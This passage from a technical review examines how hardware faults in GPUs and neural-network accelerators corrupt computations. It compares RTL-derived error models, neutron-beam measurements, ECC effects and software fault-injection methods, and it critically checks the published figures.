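An integer result can have many wrong bits and still have a small error, as in the multiplication example. The two findings are hard to reconcile for floating-point results. The fraction of an FP32 number has only 23 bits, so 24 wrong bits must include the sign or part of the exponent. If the positions were random, the top exponent bit would be wrong three times out of four. With inputs around 0.000007, that bit should be 0, and setting it to 1 would make the result more than 100,000 times too large, so errors of this size would be common. The count of 24 covers all instructions, and it may describe integer results better than floating-point ones.

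To use the relative errors in software, they fitted a power law to each set of measurements. Under a power law, the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks by the same factor each time the size doubles, so small errors dominate and very large ones remain possible. A random number r, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, becomes a relative error through this formula:

relative error = x_min × (1 − r)^(−1/(α − 1))

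The smallest error the formula can give is x_min, and α controls how quickly large errors become rare. Both come from the simulation data. The following example uses invented values, with x_min at 0.001 and a correct result of 8.0:

| r | Relative error if α = 2 | 8.0 becomes | Relative error if α = 1.5 | 8.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 8.016 | 0.004 | 8.032 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 8.08 | 0.1 | 8.8 |
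| 0.999 | 1 | 16 | 1,000 | 8,008 |

One draw in a thousand at least doubles the result when α is 2, compared with about one in 32 when α is 1.5. The fitted value of α therefore matters most for large errors, which are the most dangerous to a network and the least often observed.

The method multiplies a result by a factor instead of flipping a bit, so a result of zero stays zero. It therefore can't reproduce a real fault in an adder, which can turn zero into another value.

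### From one instruction to a whole program

After the compute-intensive simulation, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues stored these distributions in a database and modified NVBitFI, the injector for machine instructions, to use them. The modified tool looks up the distribution for the chosen instruction's type and input size, and draws a relative error from its formula. It then changes the instruction's result by that proportion instead of flipping a bit, so an error of 100 percent doubles the result.

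The study ran at least 6,000 fault-injection trials on each of eight programs, six from scientific computing and two neural networks. The 48,000 trials took 350 GPU-hours. Injecting the same number of faults into the RTL model would have taken more than 54 years, by the study's estimate.

For comparison, they repeated the experiment with ordinary single bit flips at random positions. The table gives the program vulnerability factor, counting any change in the output. The last column is calculated from the other two.

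| Program | Single bit flip | RTL-derived error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian elimination | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Lava (particle simulation) | 0.69 | 0.91 | 32% |
| Quicksort | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1% |
| Hotspot (physics simulation) | 0.25 | 0.37 | 48% |
| LUD (matrix decomposition) | 0.82 | 0.99 | 21% |
| Matrix multiplication | 0.95 | 0.99 | 4% |
| LeNet | 0.03 | 0.04 | 33% |
| YOLOv3 (object detector) | 0.17 | 0.27 | 59% |

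According to the paper's abstract, single flips underestimate the error rate of all eight programs "by up to 48% (18% on average)". These figures appear to match only the six scientific programs, whose largest increase is 48 percent and mean increase is 18 percent. Including the two networks would raise the mean to about 25 percent, and YOLOv3 would have the largest increase. The body of the paper gives 50 percent for YOLOv3, somewhat less than its table implies.

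The percentages are also relative to the lower figure. For Hotspot, 48 percent is the increase from 0.25 to 0.37. Relative to 0.37, the shortfall is 32 percent, so the single flip misses about a third of the errors, not nearly half, as "underestimates by 48%" would usually mean.

For LeNet, rounding alone could account for much of the difference between 0.03 and 0.04. The YOLOv3 result is much firmer. At an equal rate of visible errors, an engineer using single flips would expect 17 wrong outputs in a hundred, while the RTL-derived errors give 27.

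A likely reason is that many single-bit flips barely change the value. Flipping any one of the lowest 13 bits of a 32-bit FP32 number (bits 0 to 12) changes its value by less than 0.05 percent. A random flip hits one of these bits about 41 percent of the time, and the change usually has little effect on the network's output.

In all the trials in the table, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues corrupted only one thread, even where the simulation had shown wider damage, to make the comparison with single flips fair. The gap between 0.17 and 0.27 is therefore due only to the more realistic error sizes.

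### When a whole tile goes wrong

A second simulation used threads that work together, to show what wider errors do to a neural network. Matrix multiplication accounts for more than 70 percent of the operations in a convolutional network, the usual design for image recognition. GPUs split a large multiplication into small tiles, which here were eight numbers by eight. The simulator injected faults into the scheduler and the pipeline while the RTL model computed single tiles with inputs modelled on LeNet and YOLOv3.

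The scheduler was the least vulnerable part in the single-instruction tests, but in the tile test it was more vulnerable than the pipeline. Many of the instructions in a matrix multiplication calculate addresses and thread numbers, which puts more load on the scheduler. Pipeline faults also had more chances to disappear, for example when the program multiplied a wrong number by zero.

The wrong numbers formed regular shapes in the output tile:

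| Wrong elements in the tile | Faults in the scheduler | Faults in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| One row | 0.96% | 45.4% |
| One column | 0.07% | 1.36% |
| A row and a column | 0.45% | 1.04% |
| A block | 5.77% | 7.29% |
| Scattered | 0.69% | 0.42% |
| All or nearly all | 54.6% | 4.17% |

The table excludes errors in a single element. Over half of the scheduler's errors corrupted the entire tile. Pipeline faults tend to corrupt rows partly because this program computes the matrix row by row. In a program that worked column by column, the same fault might corrupt a column instead. Error patterns measured at this level therefore depend on both the chip and the program.

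Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues then injected errors with these shapes into the two networks. In each trial, the tool picked a random tile in a random layer and corrupted its elements in one of the shapes, again drawing the error sizes from a power law. About 20 percent of the errors in LeNet and about 15 percent of those in YOLOv3 changed the classification completely. Neither the single bit flips nor the single-thread errors had caused any misclassifications in LeNet.

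Tile errors changed LeNet's output about twelve times as often as the other two kinds of error did, because LeNet is so small. Its layers average about 12,000 parameters, so the 64 wrong numbers in an 8 × 8 tile are a considerable part of what a layer computes. In YOLOv3, whose layers average 100,000 parameters, tile errors changed the output about as often as single-thread errors did. A present-day network is far larger than either, so one bad tile would be an even smaller part of a layer.

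These percentages describe what happens after a fault has corrupted a tile. Calculating the probability that a fault in the chip causes a misclassification would also require the fault rate of each part of the core. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues did not have those rates, so they mixed the error patterns from the different parts without weighting them. The scheduler has about 14 percent of the flip-flops they studied, and most faults in it have no effect. The experiment shows that single-bit flips miss a harmful kind of error in LeNet, but how much such errors raise the failure rate of a real chip is still unknown.

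### Is a wrong result usually wrong in one bit or in many?

Earlier simulations of arithmetic units contradict the figure of 24 wrong bits. In *Characterizing the Impact of Soft Errors Affecting Floating-point ALUs*, Subasi, Chang and colleagues (2018) flipped single bits inside RTL descriptions of floating-point adders, multipliers and dividers. They found "a rich distribution of errors" at the output, which suggests that one internal flip can have many different results. However, two gate-level studies from the same year found that the most common result is a single wrong bit.

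Chang and colleagues studied integer and floating-point units in ordinary processors. Their tool runs a scientific program at nearly normal speed and stops at one randomly chosen instruction. It passes the instruction's operands to a gate-level simulation of the corresponding circuit, injects faults there until one changes the result, and lets the program continue with the wrong value. Long programs ran only about four times slower. Because the simulation uses the actual operands, it doesn't rely on three coarse input ranges as the GPU study did.

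Across nine programs, 78 percent of the wrong results had exactly one wrong bit. The rest had several, whose positions were correlated in ways that depended on the circuit and the data. For example, errors in the exponent bits of the floating-point adder tended to occur together in one program but not in another.

*SwapCodes* (2018), a proposal for catching arithmetic errors in GPUs, tested six arithmetic units built from a more modern 16-nanometre library. Here too most wrong results had one wrong bit, although in some units, especially the 64-bit floating-point ones, about a quarter had four or more. The paper gives two reasons why single-bit errors are so common. The lowest bits of a result are often finished early and held in registers until the rest is ready, and a flip in one of them changes no other bit. Floating-point units also contain many circuits that only shift bits, and a wrong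 bit passes through these without corrupting others.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counts. The two gate-level studies inject faults only into arithmetic units, while the count of 24 appears to include errors from the scheduler and pipeline as well. When a thread fails to write its result or uses the wrong operand, the number left in the register can be unrelated to the correct one. The struck component also matters. Chang and colleagues found more multi-bit errors from faults in internal registers than from faults in gates, and Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues measured their targets in flip-flops. The circuits also differ, and none of the three studies used the arithmetic units of a commercial GPU.

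Measurements on real hardware suggest that the number of wrong bits depends heavily on the instruction. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* reports a neutron-beam test of a K40 GPU in which about three-quarters of the wrong integer additions had one wrong bit, while every wrong floating-point multiply-add had at least two. Multiply-add is the main operation in a neural network, so these results give a reason to doubt that a 78 percent average over scientific programs would hold for a network, although the test recorded few events per instruction.

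Although a single bit flip got 22 percent of the error patterns wrong, it predicted program outcomes well. Chang and colleagues compared it with their gate-level errors and found that the SDC and DUE rates of the nine programs each differed by at most 4 percentage points. Flipping two random bits, or replacing the result with a random number, predicted the outcomes less accurately than flipping one.

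This result does not necessarily conflict with the 0.17 against 0.27 for YOLOv3, because the two groups started from different error patterns, one dominated by single wrong bits and the other by moderate changes to the whole number. Chang and colleagues tested no neural networks, and they left out faults that affect more than one instruction, which excludes the scheduler. *SwapCodes* also omits control circuits, because earlier work had found that control errors cause crashes rather than silent errors. In the GPU simulation, this held for the pipeline's control registers but not for the scheduler, whose faults silently corrupted whole tiles.

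The two models also stopped agreeing when Chang and colleagues added an error detector. A residue checker divides the inputs by a small number, such as 3, and uses the remainders to predict the remainder of the result. For 13 × 11, the remainders are 1 and 2, so the product must leave a remainder of 2, as 143 does. The faulty 147 leaves 0, so the checker reports an error. It would miss a fault that turned 143 into 149, because 149 also leaves 2.

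A modulo-3 residue checker misses an error only if the error changes the result by a multiple of 3. A single flipped bit changes a number by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 3. In a campaign with only single flips, the checker will therefore catch every error, even if real faults in the circuit cause errors that it misses. Researchers need multi-bit patterns to test a detector, even if those patterns hardly change the failure rate of an unprotected program.

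### Newer GPUs and tensor cores

The G80 has no tensor cores, the units that multiply small matrices in one step and do most of the arithmetic in today's networks. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues argue that modern GPUs still have schedulers and pipeline registers and that the basic instructions have changed little. This makes it plausible that a scheduler fault still affects many threads. However, the argument doesn't justify applying the exact numbers, such as 28 threads or the share of ruined tiles, to modern GPUs, and it doesn't cover tensor cores.

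Several groups have since simulated tensor cores in detail, though mainly with permanent faults. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) used the RTL of NVIDIA's H100, a GPU widely used to train language models, and collected over 6,000 error patterns. In one example, a stuck bit in a tensor core's data path produced three-by-three patches of wrong elements across the output matrix, with the same bit flipped in each wrong element. A software-level bit flip changes a value in much the same way but affects far fewer elements.

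Limas Sierra (2026), in *New techniques for the Reliability Evaluation of AI-oriented Hardware Accelerators*, injected permanent faults into a model of a tensor core's dot-product units, which multiply pairs of numbers and add up the products. The wrong elements formed stripes and clusters in the 16 × 16 output tile, and their positions depended on which unit handled which warp. Most errors were smaller than 1 in absolute value, but faults in exponent bits caused a few very large ones.

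A transient fault corrupts only the calculation under way. A particle strike in a dot-product unit should therefore produce only a small part of such a stripe, perhaps a single element. The sizes of the errors may carry over better than their shapes, since the wrong bit passes through the same adders in both cases. Neither study tests this directly.

In control logic, the permanent-fault studies found that errors spread widely, as the older simulation did. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, used a gate-level model of a production data-centre GPU and found that stuck bits in control units often corrupted 20 to 75 percent of the output from one of the GPU's processor blocks. Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues (2023) translated permanent faults in such units into software errors, 45 percent of which caused silent data corruption.

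Jia and colleagues made the closest comparison for transient faults in tensor cores, although they did not simulate the circuit. Their tool, TensorDynamic, flips bits in the registers where a tensor-core instruction writes its results, while an image network runs on a real GPU. They compared this with flipping bits in the finished output of a layer, as tools such as PyTorchFI do. For the same number and severity of errors, the networks consistently appeared more vulnerable when the flips were in the layer's output than when they were in the registers.

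Jia and colleagues attribute this to when the fault is injected. A tensor core builds each output from many partial sums, and injecting the fault after the layer has finished skips both this process and the way the GPU divides the work among threads. Their finding is the opposite of the YOLOv3 result, where the simple model was too optimistic. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, however, kept the place of injection and replaced the bit flip with an error taken from hardware simulation. Jia and colleagues kept the bit flip and moved it earlier in the calculation, so their comparison cannot show whether a particle strike in a tensor core produces a bit flip there at all.

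## Neutron-beam tests of GPUs running neural networks

Circuit simulations need a chip design that NVIDIA does not publish for its current GPUs, and they cannot show how often each part of the chip fails. Neutron-beam tests avoid both problems. Researchers place a working GPU in the beam, run a neural network on it repeatedly, and compare each output with that of the fault-free golden run.

The neutrons reach every part of the exposed chip, including the schedulers and other circuits that no software injector can access. Larger or more sensitive parts suffer more faults, as they would in ordinary use, so the results include each kind of fault in its natural proportion. However, researchers see only a wrong output or a crash and cannot tell where the fault began. Rech (2022), in *Can we Rely on Self-Driving Cars?*, marks the steps between the particle and the output as unknown.

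### Two GPUs in the beam

*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* reports a French and Italian team's tests of two NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, the Tesla K40 and the newer Tesla V100, at the ChipIR facility at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in Britain and the LANSCE facility at Los Alamos. Each square centimetre received about 3.5 million neutrons per second, compared with about 13 per hour at sea level. Even so, fewer than one run in a thousand went wrong, so two neutrons were unlikely to affect the same run.

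The K40 ran two object detectors, YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN, and the image classifier ResNet. The V100 ran YOLOv3 in FP16 and in FP32. Each network spent at least 24 hours in the beam.

For the K40, the team narrowed the beam to two centimetres so that it missed the DRAM beside the processor, which let them safely switch ECC off. The V100's DRAM is too close to the processor for that, so they tested the V100 only with ECC on. The results cover faults in the processor chip, not in the main memory.

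The team published failure rates only relative to a baseline, to protect business-sensitive data, so readers can compare configurations but can't check whether any meets the 10 FIT limit for cars.

Crashes and hangs were more common than silent data corruption (SDC) in every neural network test. Turning on ECC raised the rate of crashes and hangs by up to 30 percent, because ECC stops the program when it detects a double bit flip.

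### What ECC did to critical errors

The team counted an error as tolerable if it left every detection or classification unchanged, and as critical otherwise. The ResNet shares in this table come from Rech, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Network on the K40 | SDC rate with ECC, as a share of the rate without | Critical share without ECC | Critical share with ECC | Critical errors per 100 SDCs without ECC | Critical errors left with ECC |
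|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | 21% | 8% | 61% | 8 | 13 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.6% | 5% | 25% | 5 | 3 |
| ResNet | 22% | 8% | 16% | 8 | 4 |

In the study's final version, the SDC rates with ECC on are 21, 13.6 and 22 percent "less than" the rates with ECC off, so ECC would have removed only about 14 to 22 percent of the SDCs. An earlier version, *Characterizing Deep Neural Networks Neutrons-Induced Error Model* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022), gives the rates with ECC on as those same percentages of the rates with ECC off.

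The earlier wording is almost certainly right. Under the later wording, turning ECC on would have increased YOLOv1's critical errors sixfold, which nothing about how ECC works would explain. Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech also report, in *Understanding and Improving GPUs’ Reliability Combining Beam Experiments with Fault Simulation*, that ECC cut tolerable errors tenfold. The table implies a cut of about elevenfold for YOLOv1, ninefold for Faster R-CNN and fivefold for ResNet, whereas the later wording implies threefold at most.

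The share of YOLOv1's SDCs that were not tolerable therefore rose from 8 to 61 percent mostly because ECC removed tolerable ones. Without ECC, 92 of every 100 SDCs were tolerable. ECC removed about 84 of those 92, mostly harmless single flips in caches and registers, and left the more damaging faults in arithmetic units and schedulers.

The study concludes that ECC is ineffective against critical errors, but its figures support this only for YOLOv1, where the number of critical errors rose from 8 to 13 with ECC on. The rise may well be chance, since ECC has no obvious way to cause such errors and a day or so in the beam probably yields few of them. For the other two networks, the figures imply that ECC removed about a third of the critical errors in one and more than half in the other.

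Single bit flips in stored values therefore represent most silent data corruptions on a K40 without ECC, but not the critical errors that remain when ECC is on.

### The shapes of the errors

To see what neutron-induced faults do to the numbers inside a network, the team ran large matrix multiplications in the beam. They sorted the wrong results by shape:

- single: one wrong element
- line: several wrong elements in one row or column
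- square: four or more wrong elements in a rectangle
- random: scattered wrong elements

In most cases, one neutron corrupted more than one element. In Rech's figures for convolutions, the main operation in image networks, on a GPU, 43 percent of errors corrupted a single element, 45 percent corrupted a square of elements and 12 percent corrupted a line. An injector that corrupts one element of a layer's output would therefore reproduce the shape of fewer than half of these errors.

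The team considers square errors the most dangerous shape for a neural network. Each tile of a large multiplication runs on one of the GPU's processor blocks. If a fault sends a thread to the wrong block, or some threads fail to wait for the others, most of the tile can be wrong. Squares make up a larger share of the errors when ECC is on, because ECC corrects the memory faults behind many single and line errors.

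This agrees with the simulated scheduler faults that ruined whole tiles, though it does not prove the same cause.

The V100's tensor cores produced more single-element errors than ordinary multiply-and-add instructions did. The bit-flip model may therefore suit tensor cores somewhat better, at least in the number of elements corrupted.

### Four fault models in software

The team then tried to reproduce the beam results by injection. They extended NVBitFI with two models based on the earlier register-transfer-level (RTL) simulations, and compared four in all:

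- a single bit flip in one instruction's result
- a random value in place of that result
- a random value in one result of every thread in a warp
- a zero in one result of every thread in a warp

In matrix multiplications, a single bit flip always produced exactly one wrong element, whatever the number format. With ordinary instructions, the warp-wide fault models produced square patterns of wrong elements in 99 percent of cases for FP16 and 95 percent for FP32. With tensor cores, the shares were 95 percent for FP16 and 69 percent for FP32.

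For YOLOv3, the team injected 2,000 faults per model and format:

| Fault model | What the percentage counts | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bit flip | All SDCs | 9.3% | 2.9% |
| Zero across a warp | All SDCs | 13.7% | 4.0% |
| One random value | Critical SDCs | 26.9% | 39.0% |
| Random values across a warp | Critical SDCs | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| Mix of all four | All SDCs | 27.6% | 25.7% |

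Writing zeros to all 32 threads of a warp did little more harm than flipping a bit, but writing one random value did much more harm. For this network, the size of the errors mattered more than the number of threads affected.

In the beam, 21 percent of YOLOv3's SDCs were critical in FP16 and 27 percent in FP32. The team reports that a mix of all four fault models came very close to these figures. The mix gave a critical-error figure 3.53 times that of single flips in FP16 and 8.66 times in FP32. They conclude that single flips are unrealistic for judging neural networks on GPUs and can understate how serious the errors are.

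### How much the match proves

The match depends on how much weight each fault model gets. Pooling 2,000 injections from each would weight them equally, and the published percentages are consistent with equal weights. But nothing suggests that real faults divide equally among the four models. Because the FP32 results range from under 3 to about 50 percent, a suitable mix can reproduce any value in between. For example, half single flips and half warp-wide random values would also give about 27 percent. Matching the beam's figure therefore doesn't show that this mixture of errors occurs in the chip.

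Another weakness is that, to save time, the team injected faults only while YOLOv3 processed video frames that had already led to critical errors in the beam. Many of these frames were probably easy to disturb, for example because the network was barely confident that it had detected a pedestrian. The beam percentages, in contrast, cover all the frames. This matters less when comparing the four fault models with one another, since they all used the same frames.

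The beam and injection percentages also seem to have different denominators. A beam test cannot count neutrons that had no effect, so its 21 and 27 percent are shares of the SDCs. The injection percentages appear to be shares of all injected faults. In FP32, the two random-value models must account for at least 84 percent of the mix's SDCs, because the other two models rarely changed anything. If the random-value models' 39.0 and 50.1 percent were shares of SDCs, at least about 33 percent of the mix's SDCs would have been critical.

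If the percentages are shares of injected faults and the weights are equal, about nine in ten of the mix's SDCs in FP32 were critical, compared with 27 percent in the beam. The mix would then be much harsher than real neutrons. The random values make this plausible, because nearly half of all random FP32 bit patterns exceed 100 in magnitude or are not valid numbers, while very large errors were rare in the RTL simulations.

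On this reading, the factor of 8.66 mainly reflects how often single flips leave the output unchanged. The mix changed the output 8.9 times as often as single flips in FP32 and 3.0 times as often in FP16, which accounts for most or all of the difference in critical errors.

The factor also depends on a very low baseline of 2.9 percent for single flips. In the earlier experiment with RTL-derived errors, single flips changed YOLOv3's output in 17 percent of trials, and the mix's 25.7 percent would be only 1.5 times that rate. The experiments used different pictures and may have defined a changed output differently.

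The error patterns are stronger evidence against the single-flip model than the ratios are, because they don't depend on weights, input images or denominators. A flip in one instruction's result always produced one wrong element in the output of a matrix multiplication, while most neutron-induced errors produced several.

### Predicting failure rates from injection

Another way to test fault injection is to predict a program's failure rate and then measure it. Fernandes dos Santos, Sastry Hari and colleagues did this in *Demystifying GPU Reliability* (2021) for fifteen programs, including YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, on K40 and Volta GPUs (the V100's generation).

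They began with tiny programs that repeat one instruction, such as an addition, and ran them in the beam to measure how often each type of instruction goes wrong. They measured register faults in the same way. Next, they injected single bit flips with NVBitFI and an older tool, SASSIFI, to estimate the vulnerability factors. The prediction combines the two:

predicted rate = activity × sum over instruction types (share of the program × error rate in the beam × vulnerability factor) + sum over memories (bits used × error rate per bit × vulnerability factor)

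"Activity" is the GPU's occupancy (a measure of how many threads are active) multiplied by the number of instructions it completes per clock cycle. With ECC on, the memory part drops to about zero.

For most programs, the predicted and measured SDC rates differed by less than a factor of five. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues regard this as promising, given how many parts of the chip the calculation leaves out. The predictions are accurate enough to tell a very vulnerable program from a robust one, but not to check a safety limit, since a program predicted to have 4 FIT could actually have 20 FIT, twice what the car standard allows.

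The predictions were too low in 25 of 38 cases. In the 2021 paper's average differences, some of which are below threefold, overestimates cancel underestimates. *Understanding and Improving GPUs' Reliability* averages the size of the errors regardless of direction, and reports five- to sixfold with ECC off and eight- to elevenfold with ECC on. A few very poor predictions, the worst off by more than a hundredfold, raise these averages.

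Predictions are more accurate with ECC off because most errors then start in memory, where a single bit flip is a good model. With ECC on, more errors start in circuits that the injectors cannot reach. Predictions were also less accurate for programs that leave much of the GPU idle. In these programs, a larger share of the errors probably comes from managing threads and memory, which the formula leaves out.

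On the K40 without ECC, the measured SDC rate was 12 times the prediction for the object detector YOLOv2 but a seventh of the prediction for YOLOv3, so no single correction factor could fix both. The errors may come partly from the vulnerability factors, which were taken from the newer GPU because the tools could not inject faults into NVIDIA's own libraries on the K40.

Even the accurate predictions rely on error rates measured in the beam, so the experiment does not show that software injection alone can predict a failure rate. The results support using single bit flips as a rough guide to what happens after an instruction has gone wrong.

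For crashes and hangs, the method failed completely:

| GPU | Measured rate divided by predicted rate, ECC off | ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| K40 | 120 | 629 |
| V100 | 60 | 46,700 |

Most crashes evidently start outside the arithmetic units and memories that the formula includes, such as in the hardware scheduler or in communication with the host computer. Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs*, later identified illegal memory accesses and interface errors as likely sources.

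### Other chips and other disturbances

Errors in convolutions followed different patterns on Google's TPU, a dedicated accelerator, than on a GPU. In Rech's figures, 64 percent of the TPU's errors affected one element, 19 percent were scattered, 11 percent formed squares and 6 percent formed lines. The TPU's errors were also much smaller. 91 percent of its INT8 errors changed the value by just 1, while the GPU's errors varied widely in size.

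Single bit flips can be more severe than real faults as well as milder. A random flip in an INT8 number changes it by 1 only one time in eight, and the other seven possible flips change it by 2 to 128. Flipping random bits in a layer's output would therefore greatly exaggerate the size of the errors on this chip, although it would match their shape more often than on a GPU.

Later beam tests used vision transformers, which apply the design behind language models to images. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* evaluates twelve of them on two generations of NVIDIA GPUs. It combines more than 70 hours of beam time with more than 600 hours of software fault simulation, and starts from the error patterns in individual operations instead of assuming a bit flip. *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Loureiro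 Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) reports beam tests of vision transformers on Google's small, low-power version of the TPU.

An electromagnetic pulse is a cheaper way to disturb a real chip than a neutron beam. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) held a small coil over Intel's USB accelerator and pulsed it once per trial, either while the accelerator classified 512 pictures or shortly before it started. They ran 256 trials for each combination of timing and image classifier, using three classifiers.

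Depending on the classifier and timing, 18 to 31 percent of the pulses cut accuracy from over 70 percent to below 5 percent, where it stayed until someone reloaded the model. Another 12 to 40 percent of the pulses made the device hang or fail. For two of the classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, intermediate accuracies were rare.

The collapse persisted, as it would after a flip in a weight rather than an activation. A flip in a randomly chosen weight would rarely do so much damage, though some flips in high-order bits can. Kučerák and colleagues could not tell whether the pulse had changed weights, the compiled program or the chip's settings. Flipping bits in tensors in software cannot represent damage to the program or the settings, or reproduce the hangs.

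The experiment shows which failures are possible on this chip, but these percentages are weak evidence of how often such failures occur in use. The researchers tested a single device and chose a spot on the chip where pulses often caused errors. A pulse can also disturb a much larger area than a neutron does. Measuring how common the failures are would require a neutron beam.

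## Dedicated accelerators: how data reuse turns one flipped bit into many wrong neurons

Google's TPU and Intel's USB stick are dedicated accelerators, chips designed to run neural networks and little else. They move data along fixed routes, so an engineer who knows a route can work out which results each flip-flop affects. To save energy, they fetch a value once and use it many times. If one of its bits flips, the error enters every calculation that uses the value while it is wrong. The number of calculations affected depends on where along the route the fault occurs.

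### The route from buffer to output

He, Balaprakash and Li (2020), in *FIdelity*, describe four stages that accelerators generally share:

1. The chip fetches inputs and weights from main memory and stores them in buffers on the chip.
2. Sequencing logic sends pairs of inputs and weights to the computing units.
3. Multiply-accumulate (MAC) units multiply each pair and add the product to a running total, the partial sum.
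4. Further circuits add a constant called the bias, apply the network's non-linear function and write the result back to memory.

Each finished result is one output neuron of the layer.

Many accelerators arrange their MAC units as a systolic array. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) simulates an array in which each unit keeps its weight while inputs move from left to right and partial sums move from top to bottom. If two units in one column hold the weights 3 and 5 and receive the inputs 2 and 4, the upper unit computes 2 × 3 = 6 and passes it down. The lower unit adds 4 × 5 = 20, and the column outputs 26.

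If a particle flips the bit worth 4 in the lower weight, the 5 becomes 1 and the column outputs 10. The column also multiplies the next inputs by the wrong weight, so it keeps producing wrong results until the array loads a new weight. If the particle flips a bit in the partial sum 6 instead, only this one output is wrong.

### Counting the wrong neurons

The reuse factor of a flip-flop is the largest number of output neurons that it can affect when one of its values is wrong. He and colleagues calculate it from block diagrams and the accelerator's schedule, without an RTL model:

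1. Note what kind of value the flip-flop holds and where it sits on the route.
2. Count the clock cycles for which it holds the same value.
3. For each of those cycles, list the MAC units that read the value.
4. For each MAC unit, count the cycles during which it goes on using the value.
5. List the output neurons that the unit computes in those cycles. The number of different neurons on the list is the reuse factor.

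They applied the method to NVDLA, an accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published. In their configuration, 16 MAC units work in parallel, each on a different output channel. A convolutional layer produces many channels, each a grid of neurons that all use the same filter. Each input goes to all 16 units at once and stays in its register for one cycle, so a flip in that register corrupts 16 neurons, at the same position in 16 channels.

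A weight goes to only one unit, but a register holds it for 16 cycles while the unit computes 16 neighbouring neurons one after another. If a particle flips a bit of the weight in the first cycle, all 16 neurons are wrong, and if it does so in the last cycle, only one is. The software model picks the cycle at random, which gives 8.5 wrong neurons on average.

The number of neurons that one flipped bit can corrupt depends on the accelerator's design. In an array modelled on Eyeriss, a research accelerator, each column of MAC units passes its weights on to the next. If the array has k columns, a bit flip in one weight can corrupt k neurons, each in a different row of the output.

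The position of the fault makes a large difference in a layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 output channels and 56 × 56 neurons per channel. If a weight is wrong before it enters the buffer, the buffer stores the wrong value and the whole channel uses it, which is 56 × 56 = 3,136 neurons. An input that is wrong before the buffer affects up to nine positions in each of the 64 channels, or 576 neurons. The table combines this example with the composition of NVDLA:

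| What the flip-flop holds | Share of flip-flops | Wrong neurons in the example | How software imitates the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, before the buffer | 4.8% | Up to 3,136 | Flips a bit of the weight for the whole layer |
| Input, before the buffer | 2.5% | Up to 576 | Flips a bit of the input for the whole layer |
| Weight, after the buffer | 21.6% | 1 to 16 | Uses the flipped weight for those neurons only |
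| Input, after the buffer | 16.2% | 16 | Uses the flipped input for those neurons only |
| Partial sum or output | 37.9% | 1 | Flips a bit of one partial sum or output |
| Local control signal | 5.7% | 1 | Puts a random value in one output |
| Global control signal | 11.3% | Many or all | Counts the run as a failure |

A tool that flips a bit in a stored weight and then runs the layer reproduces only the case in the top row. If the fault is in a weight register after the buffer, the tool corrupts at least about 200 times as many neurons as the real fault would. Flips in stored weights and finished activations can together represent faults in at most about 45 percent of NVDLA's flip-flops, and only if the tool chooses between them in the right proportions.

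Like the GPU simulations, the method starts from one flipped bit in one flip-flop. It differs only in how it translates that flip into software. The injector recomputes the affected neurons with the flipped value and leaves the others unchanged.

### Checking the method against the circuit

To test the method, He and colleagues injected 60,000 faults into an RTL simulation of NVDLA, 10,000 in each of six layers from five networks. About 83 percent of the faults had no effect on the layer's output. For the other 10,028, they injected the corresponding error in software and compared the two results by hand.

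In all 8,262 cases where the fault struck the datapath (the registers that hold inputs, weights, partial sums and outputs), the software model produced the same wrong neurons, with the same wrong values, as the hardware. This is much stronger evidence than a matching average error rate, because errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out. However, the comparison leaves out faults that the hardware masked, so it could not reveal errors that occur only in the software model.

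The match was weaker for control signals. A local control flip-flop may hold a bit that marks a multiplier's result as valid. If the bit wrongly changes to "invalid", the hardware drops a result, and if it wrongly changes to "valid", the hardware accepts whatever number is on the wires. That number is hard to predict without the circuit, so the software model uses a random one. In the 138 local control cases, the model always identified the right neuron but gave it a different wrong value than the hardware did. He and colleagues expect the differences to average out over many trials but did not demonstrate this. In the GPU experiments, errors from random values were probably much larger than real ones.

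Global control flip-flops hold settings such as layer size, or counters that step through the buffer's addresses. The model treats every fault in one of these flip-flops as a failure if the flip-flop is active. When He and colleagues ran the rest of the network after such faults, about 9.5 percent of the faults left the final answer correct, so the assumption is slightly too pessimistic.

The 9.5 percent probably excludes idle flip-flops. If the 60,000 faults were spread evenly over the whole chip, about 6,800 hit global control, but only 1,628 of the unmasked cases were in that class. The method estimates separately how often each part of the chip is idle.

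Only 72 of those 1,628 faults made the simulated chip hang, and the rest let the layer finish with wrong numbers. Both count as failures here, but a car's computer can detect that a chip has stopped, while wrong numbers give no warning.

### How much control faults matter

He and colleagues then ran 46 million injections in software and combined the results as follows:

failure rate = fault rate per flip-flop × number of flip-flops × average over layers of [sum over classes (share of flip-flops × chance of being active × chance that the error causes a failure)]

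The average gives more weight to layers that take longer to run. The object detector Yolo had a failure rate of 9.5 FIT when a result counted as wrong if its precision changed by more than 10 percent. The road-vehicle limit of 10 FIT applies to the whole chip of a self-driving car. He and colleagues estimate that NVDLA's flip-flops would occupy about 2 percent of such a chip's area, so their share of the limit is about 0.2 FIT.

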